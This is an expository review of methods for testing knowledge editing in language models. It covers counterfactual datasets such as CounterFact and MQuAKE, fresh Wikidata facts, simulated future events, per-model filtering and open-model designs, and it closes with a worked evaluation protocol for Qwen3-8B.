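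*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such conflicts are. For each edit, the researchers counted the Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject and its original object. They tested CounterFact, the counterfactual part of MQuAKE, and ParallelEvents, their own dataset of invented future events.

| Dataset | Subject and original object share at least 1,000 pages |
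|---|---|
| MQuAKE, counterfactual part | 38.43% |
| CounterFact | 10.16% |
| ParallelEvents | 0.39% |

One MQuAKE edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, although 120,340 pages mention both the UK and Europe. A CounterFact edit moves Mozambique from Africa to Antarctica. After an edit like that, it is unclear how the model should answer questions about the country's neighbours, climate or football federation.

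Zheng and colleagues then edited such high-co-occurrence pairs in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked 42 related questions about each. The model answered 17.86% correctly, which they attribute to conflict with its earlier knowledge. That explanation is plausible but not well tested, because they give no matching figure for rare pairs and the questions may just have been hard. They also describe the edits as fine-tuning in one place and as text in the prompt in another, and neither is a locate-then-edit method.

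Some of these questions may have no right answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that even a simple edit can be consistent with many possible worlds. If a model were edited so that the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the edit would not determine where the prime minister lived instead.

The conflict matters a great deal for testing whether an edit has the right consequences. It matters less for CounterFact's standard scores, which cover only the edited prompt, its rewordings and facts about other subjects. About nine in ten CounterFact pairs also fall below the 1,000-page mark.

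A newer version of the design starts from what a particular model has learned. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called COUNTER. Qwen3-4B wrote encyclopedia pages from memory, and a second model rewrote each page with different names, dates and numbers, keeping the changes consistent throughout. In one of the 252 resulting documents, the video game *Resident Evil Village* comes from Aetheris Studios in 2034 instead of Capcom in 2021. Because the first draft comes from the model itself, the new version contradicts what the model learned, including its errors. Hou and colleagues also sample several answers to each question and count a failure if the old fact appears in any of them.

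Anyone can run the same procedure on a newer model and get an unpublished test. But the changes are consistent only within the document, and the rest of the model's knowledge still connects the game with Capcom.

### Fresh facts

Real changes avoid this conflict because their consequences have already occurred, but it is hard to find enough changes that are really new.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, automated the search. Their dataset, WikiBigEdit, comes from a program that works as follows:

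1. Compare two copies of Wikidata from different dates, and separate new or changed facts from unchanged ones.
2. Remove facts with very long names or more than one possible answer.
3. Pair each changed fact with a similar fact that has a different answer, to test specificity.
4. Join changed facts into two-step questions where one fact leads to the next.
5. Have language models turn the facts into questions and reword them, sometimes in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.
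6. Remove questions that give away their own answers.

The first release has 506,035 questions from eight intervals between 1 February and 1 July 2024, enough for far longer runs of edits than CounterFact's 21,919 records allow. Across the five models studied, including Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, 82% of the questions were unsolved. All five did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on older ones, as expected if the newer facts were missing from their training data.

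That comparison is based on the 10,409 questions with a known date, about 2% of the total. Many of those questions were about older facts. WikiBigEdit includes, for example, a question about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who lived some nine centuries ago, and one about which continent Krasnodar is on. Wikidata editors can add a missing fact at any time, so a new entry may record something a language model has already learned. Obscurity also explains some of the wrong answers, since the models did worse on entities that rarely appear in training text.

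Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, use a stricter rule. Wikidata gives many facts a start date. Let $t_1$ be the model's cutoff and $t_2$ the day of the test. A change from $o_{\text{old}}$ to $o_{\text{new}}$ enters the dataset only if

$$t_1 < \text{start}(o_{\text{new}}) \le t_2 \quad\text{and}\quad o_{\text{new}} \neq o_{\text{old}} .$$

For a model with a cutoff in early 2023, Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami that summer qualifies. The second condition excludes a player who leaves a club and then returns to it. Human checkers found that 96.7% of the answers to single-step questions were correct. Wu and colleagues built their dataset to test reading comprehension, and they give the model a document that contains the answer, but the same rule could select facts for an edit test.

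They overstate the result by calling it strictly contamination-free. Newspapers discuss transfers before players sign, and a new head of government may win an election weeks before taking office, so training data can mention either change before its official start date. Using only changes that start at least a few months after the cutoff would remove most such cases.

Research on fact-checking suggests that the problem can be large. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. Each model wrote a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, and the researchers compared the evidence in it with the evidence human fact-checkers had used. Between 17.09% and 29.30% of claims from after the cutoff were potentially contaminated, mostly because older public knowledge was enough to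 check them. The rate for edits is probably lower, because rumours often recycle old topics, unlike changes of office-holder. The contamination labels are also rough, since two of the three similarity measures agreed with human judgments on 76% and 82% of a sample.

#### Official statistics

Five models scored close to zero on CRAFT, a Chinese dataset by Tang and colleagues. Its facts come from sources that publish on a schedule, and nobody could have known the exact figures before publication.

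One part contains 4,468 monthly figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics for July 2024 to June 2025, covering finance, public budgets, telecommunications and transport. The other contains 7,800 figures from the 2023 and 2024 accounts of 390 listed companies. The edits come in pairs, and answering a third question requires both. If one edit gives a company's total assets as 2 million and another gives its liabilities as 1 million, the model should answer that its debt ratio is 0.5. Other questions replace a technical term with a synonym.

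The scripts are public, so anyone can rebuild the dataset for another period. This takes much less effort than WikiBigEdit, which requires hundreds of gigabytes of Wikidata. The drawback is that the dataset covers only a narrow kind of fact, figures for a single month or year. Models are bad at storing exact numbers, so an editor might do poorly on CRAFT but well on names. The value for July 2025 also does not make the value for July 2024 false, so many of these edits add a fact instead of replacing one.

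#### Why every release ages

A fresh fact stays fresh only for models whose training data ends before it. Suppose a researcher wants to use the first release of WikiBigEdit, and for simplicity treats every entry as a new fact:

| Model's cutoff | Intervals still usable | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8 of 8 | 506,035 |
| End of April 2024 | 3 of 8 | 226,234 |
| August 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) | 0 of 8 | 0 |

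The models in the first two rows could share a test only if the researcher used the last three intervals for both. Otherwise, a difference in their scores might come from the questions. Each newer model shrinks the shared part until nothing is left and the researcher has to collect new facts. Scores on a release built from those facts are not comparable with published scores on the old one.

A benchmark can quickly run short of questions newer than a model's cutoff. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, separated its questions by whether the source was newer than each model's cutoff, and only three questions met that condition for GPT-5.4.

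For models such as Qwen3, whose developer states no training cutoff, the only safe cutoff to assume is the release date. The training text probably ended months earlier, so this excludes some facts that could have been used for testing.

### Simulated futures

Invented events can give every current model the same unfamiliar facts. ParallelEvents contains 41 of them, set between 2030 and 2035, including natural disasters, elections, an economic crisis and the 2034 football World Cup. Zheng and colleagues built it in stages:

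1. They extracted the Wikidata records of real events of each type, to learn which facts such an event has. A typhoon has a wind speed, a location and perhaps a flood that it caused.
2. They gave these records to language models and asked for new events with the same structure. Anything already settled about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament, stayed as it was.
3. Two annotators checked the events for internal consistency, and both of them checked a fifth of the events. A typhoon's severity has to match its wind speed, and a tournament bracket has to produce one winner.
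4. They checked the events against one another, so that no two disasters strike the same place at the same time.

The language models generated the data poorly, so people had to do much of the work. Annotators discarded and regenerated about 27% of the events and corrected 35% of the entities in the rest. They also guided the election results by hand because the models produced unrealistic vote counts. The whole dataset took about 350 hours to make.

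The questions test more than recall. Some require combining about three facts in a chain, and others ask for a consequence that the inserted facts do not state, such as the effect of a disaster on insurance premiums. These questions have sensible answers, unlike questions about an edit that places the UK in Oceania, because the events are consistent with one another and mostly with the real world.

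Established editors did very badly. Zheng and colleagues inserted 542 facts into LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | All questions | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| WISE | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| ROME | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| MEMIT | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| SYNAPSE (their own training method) | 74.1% | 87.5% |

They explain that these editors change what a model associates with an existing entity, and a model has no associations with an invented typhoon. This may be right, but hundreds of edits also damage a model, which would by itself account for ROME's score, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. AlphaEdit's result is more informative because the method still reached 69.5% edit success on the same model after 1,301 zsRE edits in tests by Ren and colleagues, so the number of edits is unlikely to fully explain its score here. Unsuitable settings may also have contributed.

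#### What new facts cannot test

Typhoon Kael, one of the invented disasters, has no old wind speed for an edit to replace. Testing that fact cannot show whether an editor can overcome strong prior knowledge, or whether the old answer comes back when the prompt changes. Those are the main difficulties with replacing a fact, and most people want editing in order to replace outdated facts. ParallelEvents also includes real entities, such as current footballers and British political parties, but a result from 2034 mostly adds new information about them and leaves earlier results true.

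Simulated future events are therefore useful for testing whether a model can learn new information. To test whether an edit can replace what the model already knows, researchers still need real-world changes or counterfactual edits.

#### Keeping a fictional test unfamiliar

The published file can leak into training data like any other. Zheng and colleagues plan to refresh it by moving the dates forward and reshuffling locations, winners and costs. Reshuffling is more useful because it changes the answers. If only the dates changed, a model trained on the file would already connect Typhoon Kael with Japan and 130 knots.

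A less laborious method is to generate a new fictional world for each test. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) takes a graph of real Wikidata facts and has a language model rename everything in it, starting with the countries and working outwards through their neighbours. The result has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 connections, and its structure comes from the real graph. *MixSD* (2026), which studies how to teach models new facts, also recommends fictional data to avoid leakage and points to PhantomWiki, a program that creates such worlds on demand. Researchers can publish a generator like this without publishing the facts from any particular test. Renamed worlds are less plausible, because no one checks them as closely as the annotators checked ParallelEvents.

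Training on fictional data can also make a model more likely to call fictional things real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asks models whether various things are real or fictional, then takes the average probability of "real" for real things and subtracts the average for fictional ones. Fine-tuning on confident documents about invented things lowered this difference from 0.938 to 0.620. The average for real things stayed the same, so the average for fictional ones must have risen. A small weight edit may not have this effect, but a test that inserts thousands of invented facts should check for it.

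### Filtering for each model

Whatever the source of the facts, a researcher can remove the ones the model already knows. Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench this way. They started with 143,557 Wikidata facts from September 2024, covering 26 topics, and dropped those with more than one right answer. The three models got this many of the remaining questions wrong:

| Model | Wrong answers found |
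|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12,619 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13,210 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 14,366 |

The benchmark measures edit success and generalization. It also measures whether the edited model can reason from the new fact, answers other questions about the subject as before, and keeps giving the new answer when a user repeatedly says it is wrong.

This design blocks leaks from any source if they are strong enough to change the model's answer. It does not detect a new answer that has become more likely without becoming the model's top answer. It also fixes the starting score only for edit success, not for other measures. After editing with GRACE, the method with the highest edit success, models did worse than before on reworded and other related questions, a drop that the edit-success score alone would not have shown.

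#### The selection effect

Filtering makes comparisons between editors on one model fairer but comparisons between models less fair. For example, a pool might contain 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and an editor might succeed on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, whichever model it edits.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions it gets wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Hard questions it gets wrong | 50 | 45 |
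| Questions in its test | 80 | 50 |
| Successful edits | 52 | 27 |
| Edit success | 65% | 54% |

The editor seems 11 points worse on the newer model, though it works equally well on both. The newer model had already learned most of the easy facts, so the filter removed them and left it with a harder test. If easy facts were harder to edit than the others, the older model would score lower instead.

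Testing both models only on questions they both get wrong removes the effect. In this example, if the older model also fails every question that the newer one fails, both would score 54%. But each added model makes the shared set smaller and its questions more obscure.

Chance also affects the selection. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a single try will label the question as unknown 70% of the time, and the unedited model might then answer it correctly on a second try. A filter that uses five tries and removes any question answered correctly at least once keeps only $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of such questions.

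#### When most errors are in the dataset

Researchers can apply the same filter to any future model, but it will yield fewer and stranger questions. Hase and colleagues note that as models learn more, the questions they get wrong are increasingly ones that are also hard for people to write and check.

When a test keeps only the questions a strong model fails, wrong answers in the dataset become a serious problem. Suppose 3.3% of the listed answers are wrong, the rate human checkers found in AntiLeakBench's single-step questions. If a model correctly answers 95% of the questions whose listed answers are right, it fails about 4.8 questions in every 100, and it is also marked wrong on the 3.3 whose listed answers are wrong. About 40% of the filtered test would then consist of edits that replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so with a strong model, someone has to check the filtered questions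 by hand.

### Known training data

The most thorough solution is to use a fully open model such as OLMo, because researchers can search its training corpus for the test items and the facts behind them. No other design lets them examine the cause of a suspicious score.

Few editing methods are ready to use on these models. Zheng and colleagues used Olmo-3-7B for their own method but did not run ROME, MEMIT, WISE or AlphaEdit on it. They cite incompatible software and the time it would take to find good settings, including which layer to edit.

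Researchers who train their own model can also choose which facts it learns. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) adds 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", to pretraining text and controls how often each appears. Models trained without the facts scored at about chance on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. The same set-up could measure how much each leaked copy of an edit target helps an editing method, although this experiment is about languages and involves no editing.

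#### A model with a fixed world

Hase and colleagues went further and controlled all of their model's training data. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them. They made some facts depend on others, so that a person's school affects their likely occupation and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. They then trained an 83-million-parameter model on the text for about five passes, until it could recall more than 90% of the facts.

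Because they knew all the evidence, they could calculate what a rational reader should believe. Let $n_o$ be the number of sentences that give object $o$ for a certain subject and relation, $N$ the number of sentences about that subject and relation, and $K$ the number of possible objects. The reader's probability for $o$ is

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1+n_o}{K+N}.$$

An edit counts as further sentences in favour of the new fact, up to 1,000 of them. Its consequences follow by averaging over the possible schools $u$:

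$$p(\text{job} \mid s) = \sum_u p(\text{job} \mid u)\, p(u \mid s).$$

Suppose that after an edit the reader assigns a 95% probability to a woman having attended a new school and 5% to her having attended the old one. If 60% of the new school's former students become politicians and 5% of the old school's do, the probability that she is a politician should be $0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.05$, or about 57%.

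They edited the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights, a method they describe as competitive with ROME. The edited model gave the new answer to the edited prompt every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed a second fact, such as the person's occupation, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time.

Leakage cannot explain either result, nor can disagreement about the right answer. No test on Llama 3 can rule out both explanations. However, the model used here is about a hundredth the size of Llama 3 8B and handles only one kind of sentence. Even before the edits, it had not learned what "not" and "or" mean. Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better. The test will remain valid because its training text is fixed, but its results will become less relevant as current models grow less like the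 one it uses.

### A worked protocol for one new model

Suppose a researcher wants to test an editing method on Qwen3-8B, which was released in April 2025 with no stated training-data cutoff. The following procedure combines the designs so that each one makes up for a weakness in another.

1. **Collect two sets of edits.** For the fresh set, take 5,000 Wikidata changes that started after October 2025, six months after the model's release, each with one right answer. For the fictional set, generate a new invented world and take 1,000 facts from it. Keep both sets private until the experiment is over.

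2. **Measure the baseline.** Ask the unedited model each question in three wordings and sample five answers to each, letting it write until it stops. Record whether it gives the old answer, the new one or something else. For the neighbouring questions, also save the probabilities of the next token.

3. **Filter.** Remove every question for which the new answer appears even once. Suppose this takes out 300 of the 5,000 fresh facts. Of the other 4,700, suppose the model consistently gives the old answer to 2,000. These are true replacements. For the remaining 2,700, the model does not reliably know the old fact, so they belong in a separate group or outside the test. Check a sample of the listed answers by hand, and publish all these counts with the results.

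4. **Edit and score.** Draw 1,000 of the 2,000 replacements, so that both sets have the same number of edits. Test single edits first, resetting the model each time, and then the whole sequence. Judge complete answers without teacher forcing. If the editor succeeds about half the time, chance can move a score based on 1,000 edits by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so smaller differences between editors mean little unless a paired comparison supports them.

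5. **Compare the model with itself.** Measure specificity by KL divergence and by top-1 and top-10 overlap with the saved probabilities. Also report accuracy on the neighbouring facts that the unedited model knew.

6. **Repeat the test on GPT-J.** This links the results to earlier work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, did something similar when they ran a new benchmark of 311,000 Wikidata edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J as well as Llama 3.1. First run CounterFact on GPT-J, to check that the editor's code reproduces published scores. Then run the fictional set, phrased as unfinished sentences for both models because GPT-J follows instructions poorly.

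The fresh set does not work the same way on GPT-J. Replacing Paris Saint-Germain with Inter Miami as Messi's club assumes that the model's original answer is Paris Saint-Germain. Messi moved there in August 2021, two months after GPT-J came out, so GPT-J would more likely answer Barcelona. The fictional facts are equally new to both models, so they are the better basis for a direct comparison.

The two sets also help to explain why an editor fails. An editor that succeeds on the fictional facts but fails on the replacements probably has trouble displacing old knowledge. The opposite result would suggest that the editor depends on what the model already associates with the subject, as Zheng and colleagues suspect of ROME and AlphaEdit. If the editor reproduces its published scores on GPT-J but fails on both sets with Qwen3, the researcher should check the choice of layers and the learning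 rate before concluding that the method is at fault.
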